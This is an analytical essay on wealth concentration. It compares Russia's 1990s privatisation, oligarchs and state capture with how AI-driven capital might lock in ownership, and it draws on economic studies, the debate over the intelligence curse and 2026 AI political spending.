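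Hellman does not claim that this proves cause and effect. The groups are small, and the statistics of those years are poor. He also had no direct measure of the winners' power, so he used political rights and the number of parties in government as stand-ins. Both correlate strongly with reform (0.78 and 0.72), but countries close to western Europe tended to have both free elections and thorough reform, so geography could account for part of the link. He concluded that governments should have given the losers more of a voice, since they had the best reason to keep the winners in check.

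### Why an owner might not want courts

*Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin, 2002) presents a model built with the Russian tycoons in mind. Each person divides their wealth between consumption, productive investment and private protection (guards, lawyers and friendly officials). People can use private protection to seize property as well as defend it. Someone who invests *k* and spends *h* on protection ends up with productive capital in proportion to *k* × *h*^*θ*, where *θ* measures how badly the state protects property. When *θ* is zero, the courts protect everyone equally and money spent on protection buys nothing.

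Everyone in the model spends the same fraction of their wealth on protection, but the same fraction buys a rich person much more of it. Final holdings are therefore proportional to wealth raised to the power 1 + *θ*. Here is an invented case, with Sonin's other parameters set to 1:

- One person has 9 units of wealth and 27 people have 1 unit each, so the rich person has a quarter of the total.
- With good courts (*θ* = 0), everyone invests half their wealth and keeps the result. The rich person has 4.5 units of productive capital and each of the others has 0.5.
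- With poor courts (*θ* = 0.5), everyone spends a fifth of their wealth on protection and invests only two-fifths. Total productive capital falls from 18 units to 14.4.
- The rich person now ends up with half of that total, 7.2 units, and each of the others with about 0.27.

The economy has lost a fifth of its productive capital, but the rich person is better off even after paying for the guards. The poorest people in the model always want full protection, and the richer someone is, the weaker the courts they prefer. If the rich also choose the policy, the country can stay in this state indefinitely.

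But once the rich have taken nearly everything, there is little left to take, and they start to want good courts too. This may be why the largest Russian owners changed their position after 2000. Guriev and Rachinsky describe how these owners took over the main business association, met regularly with President Vladimir Putin, and lobbied for lower taxes and competent judges. But they put much less effort into reforms that would mainly have helped other businesses. Those who owned carmakers won import duties on used cars that let them charge an extra $2,000 to $4,000 on cars selling for $4,000 to $8,000.

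*After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) explains why owners may fail to ask for good laws even when those laws would be the efficient outcome. An owner can build a company up or strip it by selling its assets and moving the money out of reach. Building pays only if the law will later protect the result, so an owner who doubts that it will may strip. Owners who have stripped their companies have little left for a court to protect and perhaps something to fear from one, so they would rather the rule of law came later or not at all. This argument doesn't require owners to be rich or to gain at anyone's expense. In Sonin's account a government has to limit the political power of the rich, whereas in Hoff and Stiglitz's it would help a good deal if owners believed, before they took control, that the rule of law was coming.

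### Measuring state capture

State capture means that firms shape laws and rules for their own benefit through payments or influence. It is hard to observe because neither side keeps public records. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) measured it with a 1999 survey of firms in the post-communist countries, which the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development ran together. Managers could answer without confessing to anything because interviewers asked how much their business had been affected by *other* firms' purchases of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings, by illicit party funding, and by the misuse of central bank money.

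On average 32 percent of Russian firms reported a significant effect, the same as in Ukraine. Only Azerbaijan and Moldova did clearly worse. The figure was 12 percent in Poland and 7 percent in Slovenia. Hellman and colleagues found that firms that did the buying gained from it, for example through more secure property rights, but only in countries where the practice was common. In those countries a firm could buy secure property rights for itself, much as in Sonin's model. Paying small bribes to officials brought no particular benefit. The survey recorded impressions, though, and managers in a country with a lively press may hear of more scandals, which could raise that country's figure.

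*Laws for Sale* (Slinko, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya, 2005) used documents instead. Russia's regions make many of their own laws, and a legal database contains the texts. The study followed 978 firms that were among the five largest in their region at least once between 1992 and 2000. It counted every regional act that gave one of these firms a tax break, a subsidised loan, free state property or a similar favour. A firm's share of the favours measured its influence. The concentration of favours, which is the sum of the firms' squared shares, measured how far the region was captured. It would be 0.2 if five firms had equal shares and 1 if one firm had everything.

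Favoured firms grew faster than others in sales and employment, invested more and made more profit. In regions with more capture, firms without influence stagnated, small businesses lost ground and the regional government collected less tax. Capture had no clear effect on a region's total growth, so it seems to have redistributed income more than reduced it.

*State Capture and Controlling Owners of Firms* (Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya, 2004) adds ownership data for 301 of these companies. Companies owned by tycoons with holdings in several regions received about 30 percent fewer regional favours than the average firm. But a 10 percent larger share of favours was associated with 5.4 percent growth in profitability at these companies, and with no measurable change at locally owned ones. Groups that had taken part in loans for shares received about 1.2 times as many favours as the average. The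 ownership data are from 2003 and the favours from 1996 to 2000, which the two economists admit is a serious weakness. They also could not tell whether favours caused growth or growing firms attracted favours.

Putin came to office promising to curb the tycoons. *State Capture* (Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya, 2006) extended the count of favours to 2003 and found that their concentration rose during Yeltsin's first term, then stayed about level through Putin's first term. At the end of 1999 a federal law restricted tax breaks for individual firms, which until then made up a third of all favours. The regions then gave fewer tax breaks and more subsidies, cheap loans and loan guarantees, and neither the number nor the concentration of favours changed much.

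The recipients did change. Private companies from the loans-for-shares groups lost their advantage, and companies belonging to the federal government became the most favoured. Researchers used to think of capture as something private firms do to the state, but according to Results for Development's *State Capture Matters*, many now think state actors can be captors too.

### The owners changed more than the ownership

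Being rich in Russia in 1995 did not guarantee staying rich. *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky 2009) followed 296 business leaders from 1995 to 2006, drawn from experts' rankings of the late 1990s, plus partners and hidden owners who were identified later. By 2006, 158 of them (53 percent) had lost the assets they controlled. Of these, 28 had died, retired or left in unclear circumstances. The other 130 were forced out by the government, a hostile buyer or their own partners, and 45 of those faced violence, arrest, exile or an attempt on their life.

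Which businessmen lost their property depended heavily on who was president. Braguinsky estimated the average risk of expropriation in the two periods for businessmen with a background in the Soviet elite and for newcomers without one.

| Group | Yeltsin, 1995–99 | Putin, 2000–06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet elite | 37% | 35% |
| Newcomers | 17% | 33% |
| Active supporters of Yeltsin's 1996 campaign | 27% | 44% |

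Newcomers lost the protection they had under Yeltsin, and his active supporters were in more danger than anyone else in the table. People who reported more income to the tax authorities faced a lower risk under Putin, possibly because the state rewarded honesty or because those who felt threatened had already moved their money abroad. Braguinsky's figures include managers of state companies, whom any new government might replace, so they somewhat overstate the turnover among private owners.

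The most famous owners fared worse still. Guriev and Rachinsky trace the seven or eight business groups that dominated Yeltsin's Russia. The 1998 financial crisis destroyed two of them, the banks SBS and Inkombank, and badly damaged a third. Berezovsky and Gusinsky went into exile. Khodorkovsky went to prison, and the state later took most of Yukos.

Yet the assets did not go back to the public. Abramovich ended up with Sibneft, and other companies passed to rivals or to state firms. Six Russians were on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 1997, and none were just after the crisis. By Braguinsky's count, the 2005 list had 33, whose combined wealth equalled 22.6 percent of Russia's annual output. For comparison, Guriev and Rachinsky put the 26 richest Americans' wealth in 2004 at 4 percent of US output.

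Figures for the whole population show the same pattern. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, combined household surveys with tax records, national accounts and lists of billionaires, because surveys alone miss most of the income at the top. The top tenth of Russians received under 25 percent of national income in 1990–91 and more than 45 percent by 1996. The top 1 percent held about 22 percent of household wealth in 1995 and about 43 percent in 2015. The wealth figures are less reliable than the income figures because they depend on *Forbes* estimates and on the shape of the distribution in other countries. Rich Russians held offshore wealth equal to about three-quarters of a year's national income, which suggests that many of them did not trust Russian law to protect it.

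Russian owners' property was therefore only as safe as their relations with whoever governed. Ownership stayed concentrated for decades, but about half of the individual owners stopped being owners within twelve years.

### Was speed the cause?

Russia was an extreme case of concentrated ownership. Its ten largest owners held 60 percent of the stock market, compared with 58 percent in Indonesia before the Asian crisis of 1997 and less than 35 percent in every continental European country, according to Guriev and Rachinsky. Russia also sold its industry very fast, but speed may not be the reason ownership became so concentrated. The table covers four other post-communist countries, which sold their industries by different methods and at different speeds. Its last column gives the share of firms affected by capture in the 1999 survey.

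| Country | How the state disposed of most large firms | Main years | Capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Cheap shares for insiders, vouchers, then rigged auctions | 1992–96 | 32% |
| Czech Republic | Vouchers, mostly placed with private funds | 1992–94 | 11% |
| Estonia | Majority stakes sold by tender | 1993–96 | 10% |
| Poland | Individual sales and leases, with a late voucher scheme | 1990s onwards | 12% |
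| Slovenia | Shares for insiders, public funds and private funds | 1993–98 | 7% |

The Czech government moved as fast as Russia's but treated insiders like everyone else. Any adult citizen could buy a book of vouchers for 1,000 crowns, about a week's wage, and bid for shares in well over a thousand companies. Voucher holders could not legally sell their vouchers, but they could hand them to investment funds, which ended up with about two-thirds of the total. One promoter, Viktor Kožený, attracted hundreds of thousands of people to his Harvard funds, which were unconnected to the university, by promising to pay back ten times the price of the vouchers after a year and a day. Banks ran many of the other large funds, and the state still owned much of the banks.

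The funds were supposed to supervise the companies, but the people in control often looted them through self-dealing, as in Russia. Czechs called this tunnelling, and economists elsewhere adopted the term. The country had no independent securities regulator until 1998, and in 1997 the Prague stock exchange dropped about 1,300 companies whose shares hardly traded. A Czech court later convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence. Hellman had noticed that the Czech Republic was the one thorough reformer where the richest fifth gained as much as in half-reformed countries. It was also the only one whose government was secure enough to ignore its critics. This fits Hellman's argument, though a single country is weak evidence.

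Poland freed most prices in a single month, January 1990, but took years to privatise its large firms, partly because workers' councils had to agree and governments kept changing. Its mass privatisation programme, which began only in 1995, put 512 companies into 15 investment funds, and each citizen could buy one certificate covering all the funds for 20 zlotys. Poland had already set up a stock exchange and a strict regulator in 1991. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compared Polish and Czech rules. Polish law made companies and large shareholders disclose much more, and the regulator had the power and the motive to enforce it. New companies raised money on the Warsaw exchange, while almost none did in Prague. Because the two countries had similar incomes and legal traditions, this comparison is the best available evidence that protecting investors matters.

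Estonia is the strongest counterexample to the view that speed was to blame. An agency modelled on the one that sold East German industry offered a majority of each company to a single buyer, and judged bids on price, promised investment and jobs. It sold most of Estonian industry within about four years. Citizens used their vouchers mainly for homes, land and minority shares. The sales concentrated ownership from the start, and Hellman places Estonia in a group of countries whose inequality rose steeply. But buyers had to pay, many of them were foreign, and few acquired enough companies to sway the government.

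Slovenia gave insiders about as much as Russia did, but it had the lowest capture score of the five. A 1992 law set aside 20 percent of a typical company for state pension and restitution funds, 20 percent for investment funds and 20 percent for employees, who could usually buy the remaining 40 percent at a discount. Slovenian firms already sold to western Europe, and the public funds kept large blocks of shares that no manager could easily buy up. Ownership became concentrated later, in the mid-2000s, when managers bought control of their companies with bank loans, often from state-owned banks and with the shares themselves as security. Many of these loans failed after 2008, and in December 2013 the government put about €3 billion into the banks. Bad property loans and the recession also contributed to the banks' losses.

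### What the new owners did with the firms

The public might still have gained if concentrated ownership had made companies more productive. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, followed nearly every formerly state-owned manufacturer in four countries for years before and after its sale. They compared each firm with its own earlier trend, because governments often sell the best firms first. Privatisation raised productivity by about 15 percent in Romania, 8 percent in Hungary and 2 percent in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3 percent in Russia. Sales to foreigners raised it by 18 to 35 percent in all four countries. In Russia, gains under domestic owners took five years to appear.

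*The Effects of Privatization and Ownership in Transition Economies* (Estrin, Hanousek, Kočenda and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the literature and found a similar divide. Domestic private owners mostly improved firms in central Europe, but in the former Soviet countries outside the Baltic they made no difference or made firms worse. Foreign owners did better almost everywhere.

The largest tycoons may be an exception. Guriev and Rachinsky found that productivity at their firms grew about 8 percentage points faster in 2002 than at other private Russian firms, though there was no significant difference in earlier years. Gorodnichenko and Grygorenko (2004), in *Are Oligarchs Productive*, studied almost 2,000 Ukrainian companies and also found that performance improved, after accounting for oligarchs choosing which firms to buy. They suggest that owners with larger stakes have less reason to steal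 from their companies. An owner with 30 percent keeps 30 cents of each dollar the company pays out honestly, but can keep the whole dollar by stealing it. An owner with 90 percent has little to gain from theft beyond avoiding tax. This would explain why Russia's largest companies improved only after their owners had squeezed out the small shareholders.

### Which explanations survive

Speed alone does not explain the Russian outcome, since Estonia and the Czech Republic privatized as quickly and scored about a third as high on capture. The looting in the Czech Republic does show the danger of privatizing faster than rules to protect shareholders can develop. Estonia partly avoided this problem by selling in a way that left few small shareholders.

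Low prices alone don't explain why the ownership lasted either. Czech vouchers cost very little, but everyone paid the same price. In Russia, low prices did the most harm where only a few people could get them, and even there they explain who became rich better than why nobody could later make the owners share.

Investor protection explains the difference between Prague and Warsaw well, but Czech and Polish firms reported almost the same level of state capture. Weak rules in the Czech Republic let insiders steal from small shareholders but did not give them control of the government, so state capture must have another explanation.

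Natural resources are a plausible explanation, though oil alone can't be the answer, because Ukraine had far less of it than Russia and the same capture score. Oil and metals bring in cash however badly the owner runs the company, and in Sonin's model a larger prize of this kind draws more money into private protection and slows growth. Ukraine did have steel, coal and the pipelines for Russian gas, so a weaker version of the explanation may still hold, in which the important factor is a few large sources of cash that one owner can seize.

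Prior institutions matter too. Communist rule lasted about seventy years in most of the Soviet Union and about forty in central Europe, and the prospect of joining the European Union gave some governments a strong reason to pass laws that their own rich opposed. But policy may also have mattered, because Latvia shared Estonia's history and its hopes of membership, yet sold its large firms more slowly and had a capture score of 30 percent, compared with Estonia's 10 percent.

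These comparisons cannot show how much each cause contributed. There are only about two dozen post-communist countries, and those with strong institutions also tended to have little oil, free elections and an invitation to join the European Union. Governments also did not choose their methods freely. Russia's reformers needed the consent of managers, who might well have blocked an Estonian-style tender or won it themselves.

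## Would AI wealth lock in the same way?

Ownership in Russia was concentrated, but the owners changed. People who expect AI wealth to lock in mostly fear that the same families and institutions will stay ahead permanently, even without rigged auctions. Their argument begins with wages.

### Why wages keep wealth moving

A household with $20,000 in savings that saves $6,000 of this year's pay increases its wealth by 30 percent before any investment returns, while a billionaire's salary barely changes their wealth. Saving wages is therefore the usual way for people with little wealth to narrow the gap with people who have a lot. Founders do something similar on a larger scale when they turn their work into shares. If AI comes to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, including starting companies, people will lose both ways of narrowing the gap.

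Each fortune then grows by its return minus whatever its owner spends. Suppose a group holds a share *s* of all wealth, its wealth grows at a rate *g* a year, and everyone else's grows at a rate *h*. After *t* years the group's share is

*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* / [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)^*t*].

If *g* and *h* are equal, the share never changes, however fast the economy grows. If *g* is larger, the share climbs towards 100 percent.

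If one group's wealth grows 8 percent a year for 30 years while everyone else's grows 5 percent, the group's wealth rises about 10.1-fold and everyone else's about 4.3-fold. The ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's therefore rises by a factor of 2.33. A group that starts with half of all wealth ends with 70 percent, and one that starts with 10 percent ends with 20.6 percent, even though everyone else's wealth has more than quadrupled.

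A three-point gap in growth rates could come from returns, if one side earns 10 percent and the other 7 percent and both spend 2 percent of their wealth. It could also come from spending, if both earn 9 percent but one spends 1 percent of its wealth and the other 4 percent. Small owners can hardly avoid the second kind of gap. Someone with $500,000 who needs $50,000 a year spends a tenth of their fund annually, while someone with $500 million can live very well on a hundredth.

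Fast growth shortens this process. If large fortunes grew by 100 percent a year and small ones by 50 percent, the shift that took 30 years in the example would take about three, but legislatures would not necessarily work any faster.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

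In the past, they argue, capital and labour needed each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulated more machines per worker, each extra machine earned less and each hour of work became more valuable, so accumulation limited itself. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. If *σ* and the state of technology stay constant and capital per worker grows *m*-fold, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's changes by a factor of

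*m*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

Suppose the capital share is 35 percent and capital per worker grows tenfold. If *σ* is 0.5, the capital share falls to about 5 percent, and if *σ* is 2, it rises to 63 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. In practice, the capital share did not collapse, because inventions kept giving each worker more machines to use.

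Full automation here means that every good or service has a reasonably close machine-made substitute and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high, but capital could keep growing without needing more workers, and its share of income would approach 100 percent.

Incomes would then be about as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. On a scale of 0 to 100, the US Gini coefficient is 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth, and probably well over 90 for company shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for incomes might reach a level such as 95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

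They expect the gap to widen from there, partly because some investments are open only to the rich. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Small investors cannot easily judge a company whose value lies in secret technology, so such a company can get a better price from large investors who can afford to investigate it. Their example of an asset ordinary savers could not buy was xAI, which anyone can now buy as part of SpaceX. This weakens their example more than their argument, since Amazon made its roughly ninefold gain on Anthropic before the public could buy a share.

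In the long run, they conclude, almost everything would belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the degree of risk that maximises long-run growth, and prevent their heirs from spending the fortune. Family trusts would become more important, because a family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working. Poor countries, similarly, could no longer catch up by importing machines and know-how for underused workers, as they have been doing.

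### How far would the capital share rise?

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that AI could plausibly raise the capital share, but that a rise to 100 percent needs much stronger assumptions. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and a reward for waiting of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, the next machine has to earn about 33 percent, however many machines already exist. The return might fall below that level when the capital share is 60 or 80 percent, and accumulation would stop there. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete.

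Income could become much more concentrated even if the capital share stopped short of 100 percent. At a capital share of 70 percent, a group with 20 percent of wages and 1 percent of asset income would receive 6.7 percent of national income, about half of what it gets at 35 percent. But its members could still save from their wages and increase their share of wealth. Albrecht's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that ownership would freeze than to doubt that income would concentrate.

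Others question the gap in returns. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, describes a future in which everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Inequality would then neither grow nor shrink. Trammell and Patel answer that some investments have fixed costs, which large investors can bear more easily, and that AI might either reduce or increase the small investor's disadvantage. Neither forecast is settled, because the formula is very sensitive to a difference of two or three percentage points.

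Alexander also thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate great fortunes because the economy needs entrepreneurs might not tolerate them once the owners no longer work either. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in this respect while democracy lasts.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

Alexander was replying to Rudolf Laine, who doubts that governments would redistribute. Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do. Laine observes that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin had much more funding than SpaceX for most of its history but fell far behind. AI would change this, because anyone who could pay for the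 computing could run as many copies of the best AI worker as they wanted. Newcomers could no longer beat rich incumbents by being better at the work, so whoever had capital at the start would keep the advantage.

Drago and Laine then argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. They compare a state that lives on AI income to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and has little financial reason to educate its citizens. They call the AI version the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others.

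Resource-rich autocracies can differ widely in how well they provide for their people, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Both received slightly more than $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, attribute generosity in such autocracies to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine think this fear would no longer protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

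Economists disagree about whether the resource curse exists. A Harvard Belfer Center analysis of 113 countries estimates that growth between 1970 and 2024 was about 0.9 percent a year lower where fuels and minerals made up half of exports than in countries without resources. But Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* describes a 2009 paper in which Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad argued that resource wealth may on average go with higher growth and have no consistent effect on institutions. The paper led the blogger, who had firmly believed in the curse, to reconsider.

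Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. This is reassuring for the United States, where the largest AI companies are, and much less so for countries without strong institutions. But oil never replaced the soldiers, officials and taxpayers an elected government depends on, and AI might. The main disagreement is over whether democracy can survive when voters are no longer economically useful, which no country has yet experienced.

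### The opposite worry: today's owners may lose their place

A reader replying to *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong expected people to lose control of AI systems before those systems had automated the whole economy. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches a related conclusion without assuming violence or a sudden break. He starts with Europe's landed aristocracy, which had most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

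According to Millidge, this happened because the form of capital changed. Land had been the safe and familiar investment, but the new wealth came from factories, canals and railways, which landowners did not understand well. They could not buy a little of everything, because most growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. Many industrialists began with one factory and a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they did not need to sell much of the business to the old rich. Even investors who did buy in had less influence than managers, who knew far more about the business.

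The wealth-share formula still applies, but the existing owners are now the slower-growing group. Suppose they start with all the wealth, but theirs grows by only 50 percent each time the economy doubles because newcomers get the rest of the gains. After five doublings, the economy is 32 times larger and the original owners have 7.6 times their original wealth, but only 24 percent of the total.

Anthropic provides some evidence both ways. Its seven founders started the company in 2021, and each now holds shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, which fits Millidge's account of new capital producing new owners. But Amazon and Google, which were among the largest companies of the previous era, together own shares worth about $308 billion, more than twice the founders' combined holding. Incumbents that could invest before the flotation therefore also came to own the new capital.

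Some commenters on the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, though others answered that this overlooks the many families that lost everything. A stronger objection was that industrialists worked for themselves, whereas an AI that reliably does what its owner wants would work for its owner. Today's rich could then keep most of their share, as the nobles might have if the industrialists had worked for them. On this view, solving the technical problem of making AI obedient would make it more likely that today's owners keep their position.

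Even if Millidge is right, the public might not benefit. The newcomers in his account are AI systems and the companies they run, and one narrow group of owners can replace another, as happened in Russia after 2000.

### Russia in the 1990s and AI in 2026

| | Russia in the 1990s | AI companies in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the assets | Existing state factories, mines and oil fields | New models and data centres, mostly built with private money |
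| Price | About a thousandth of Western value per worker at the voucher auctions | $1.5 trillion for Anthropic on its first day of trading |
| Who could buy | Insiders on special terms, then bidders with official help | Private investors first, then anyone with a brokerage account |
| What the government wanted | Cash, and victory in the 1996 election | Economic growth and military technology |
| Rules that lagged behind | Protection of shareholders | Rules on AI itself and on sharing its gains |
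| How an owner might lose | Expropriation, exile or violence | Competition, obsolescence or a fall in share prices |

The Russian government owned the companies it sold, so it could have chosen different buyers or terms. No such sale takes place with AI, so a government that wants a share has to buy it, tax it or bargain for it. The owners can reply that they took the risk, which makes their ownership easier to defend than that of a Russian banker who won an auction against a shell company.

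High prices also limit what a late buyer can gain. Someone who bought a block of Russian shares for almost nothing and managed to keep it made an enormous gain when the economy recovered. The price of an AI company already includes a lot of expected profit, so a saver who buys now will probably not catch up with the early investors. Buying can still keep the saver from falling further behind if profits exceed the market's expectations, but the saver takes the loss if they fall short.

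Pension funds and index funds can now buy shares in AI companies on behalf of ordinary people. Most Russians had no equivalent, and the voucher funds they did have were often poorly supervised. But people pay into pension and index funds from their wages. If wages are about to lose most of their value, people have little time left to buy, and those who most need the shares have the least money to spend on them.

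Competition may do more than any policy to keep AI developers from making enormous profits. Rival laboratories sell similar products, and some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology usually keep only a small part of the gains. Railways, for example, enriched the people who traded goods along the line more than they enriched the railway companies. Some of the gains that AI developers don't keep will reach customers as lower prices. The rest may go to the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, electricity and sites for data centres, and there may be as few of these owners as there are AI developers.

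Lock-in is more likely in the United States than it was in Russia, for two reasons. American courts protect property well, so an AI billionaire runs little risk of expropriation, and the turnover that removed so many Russian owners would be mostly absent. The United States also starts out more unequal. Russian incomes were fairly equal in 1990–91, but Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that American wealth is already more concentrated, as AI arrives, than it was in the late nineteenth century. He thinks the America of the 1950s, with its steeply progressive taxes and active competition policy, would probably have contained the harm.

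The bargaining between companies and government looks more like Russia's. According to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), the Trump administration has staked much of its economic programme on AI. It may therefore hesitate to impose terms on the few companies involved, as Yeltsin's government did when it depended on a small group of bankers.

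### Political spending in the 2026 midterms

Hellman argued that the early winners of a half-finished reform use their gains to block further reform. AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on US elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

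The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit connected with Public First on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC side of the network.

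Much of the spending went into one contest, a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry then became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races.

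Where they did compete, they mostly lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the combined spending of AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million and found that most of their spending in competitive races had backed losers. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reported that other rich donors also did badly, though California's proposed wealth tax was trailing the next day.

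These results count against the idea that AI money can already buy elections, but they are weaker evidence about its influence over laws. Money spent in safe seats goes to people who will hold office anyway and may remember who helped them. The totals also leave out nonprofit groups that need not name their donors, which Rouhandeh thinks probably account for much more. The sums are also small compared with what the owners could afford, since $79 million is about 0.005 percent of Anthropic's first-day value.

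The split between the networks gives the public some protection, because each has a reason to expose the other. But their disagreement is about safety rules, and a serious attempt to tax or share AI fortunes would threaten donors on both sides. Russia's feuding tycoons united easily when they feared a Communist would become president.

### What the figures show so far

Workers still receive about 60 percent of income, according to *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. The speakers stress how surprising it is that this share has stayed stable through two centuries of automation. The capital share has recently reached as much as 44 percent in US businesses outside farming, but Trammell and Patel note that the figure for the whole US economy is lower and flatter. AI cannot be the main cause of the fall in the labour share of American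 business, because much of that fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Profits are no clearer, because with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's, much of the income from AI may for some years appear in the accounts of chipmakers and cloud companies rather than those of the AI labs.

The national capital share is therefore likely to be a late warning. By the time it has clearly moved, the owners will already have the income. Some other measures should move sooner:

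- **The gap in returns.** A persistent lead of two or three points for large private investors over index funds would raise their share substantially within a generation, even if wages held up. The proportion of a company's growth that happens before it goes public is a useful part of this.
- **The labour needed to make machines.** If wages become a shrinking part of the cost of chips, robots and power plants, capital is getting closer to reproducing itself without workers, which is the condition Trammell and Patel's argument needs.
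- **Turnover among the richest.** Researchers would have to follow named owners over time, as Braguinsky did in Russia.
- **Favours in the law.** Researchers could count tax breaks, subsidies and exemptions that benefit a few AI companies, as they did with Russian regional laws. A rise in their concentration would be a better sign of capture than the results of elections.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the intelligence curse to push the corporate tax share towards those oil shares. But the share would also rise in a country that taxed AI companies successfully and spent the proceeds on its citizens. The rise is a warning sign only if spending on schools, health and income support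 falls as revenue from AI companies grows.

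## What to claim, when, and at what price

The capital share is likely to be a late warning, so a government that wants part of the gains from AI for the public has a reason to act early. But early on, nobody knows which companies will be worth having a claim on, or what a fair price would be.

### The timing problem

Suppose ten AI laboratories are each worth $10 billion because investors expect one to end up worth $100 billion and the other nine to fail. A 5 percent stake in any of them costs $500 million and has a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless. Once everyone knows the winner, 5 percent of it costs $5 billion.

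If market prices are fair, a government that pays for its stakes saves nothing by buying early. After waiting, a 5 percent stake in the winning laboratory costs $5 billion, ten times its early price. But a government that could not pick the winner early would have had to buy 5 percent of all ten laboratories, which also costs $5 billion.

Acting early helps when the government asks owners to give it a claim rather than sell it one. Before the race is decided, each of the ten owners might give up a claim worth $500 million in return for goodwill or lighter regulation. Once it is decided, a single owner stands to lose $5 billion and can use a $100 billion company to fight the claim. The early winners Hellman studied in post-communist countries resisted further reform for much the same reason.

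AI companies are no longer cheap, but their value is still uncertain. In February 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding their own money (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*). The round eventually raised $122 billion, which brought the valuation to $852 billion. By November the valuation was reportedly $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so a 5 percent stake had gone from $42.6 billion to $62.5 billion. OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), so the company and its investors differed by $7.5 billion on what 5 percent was worth.

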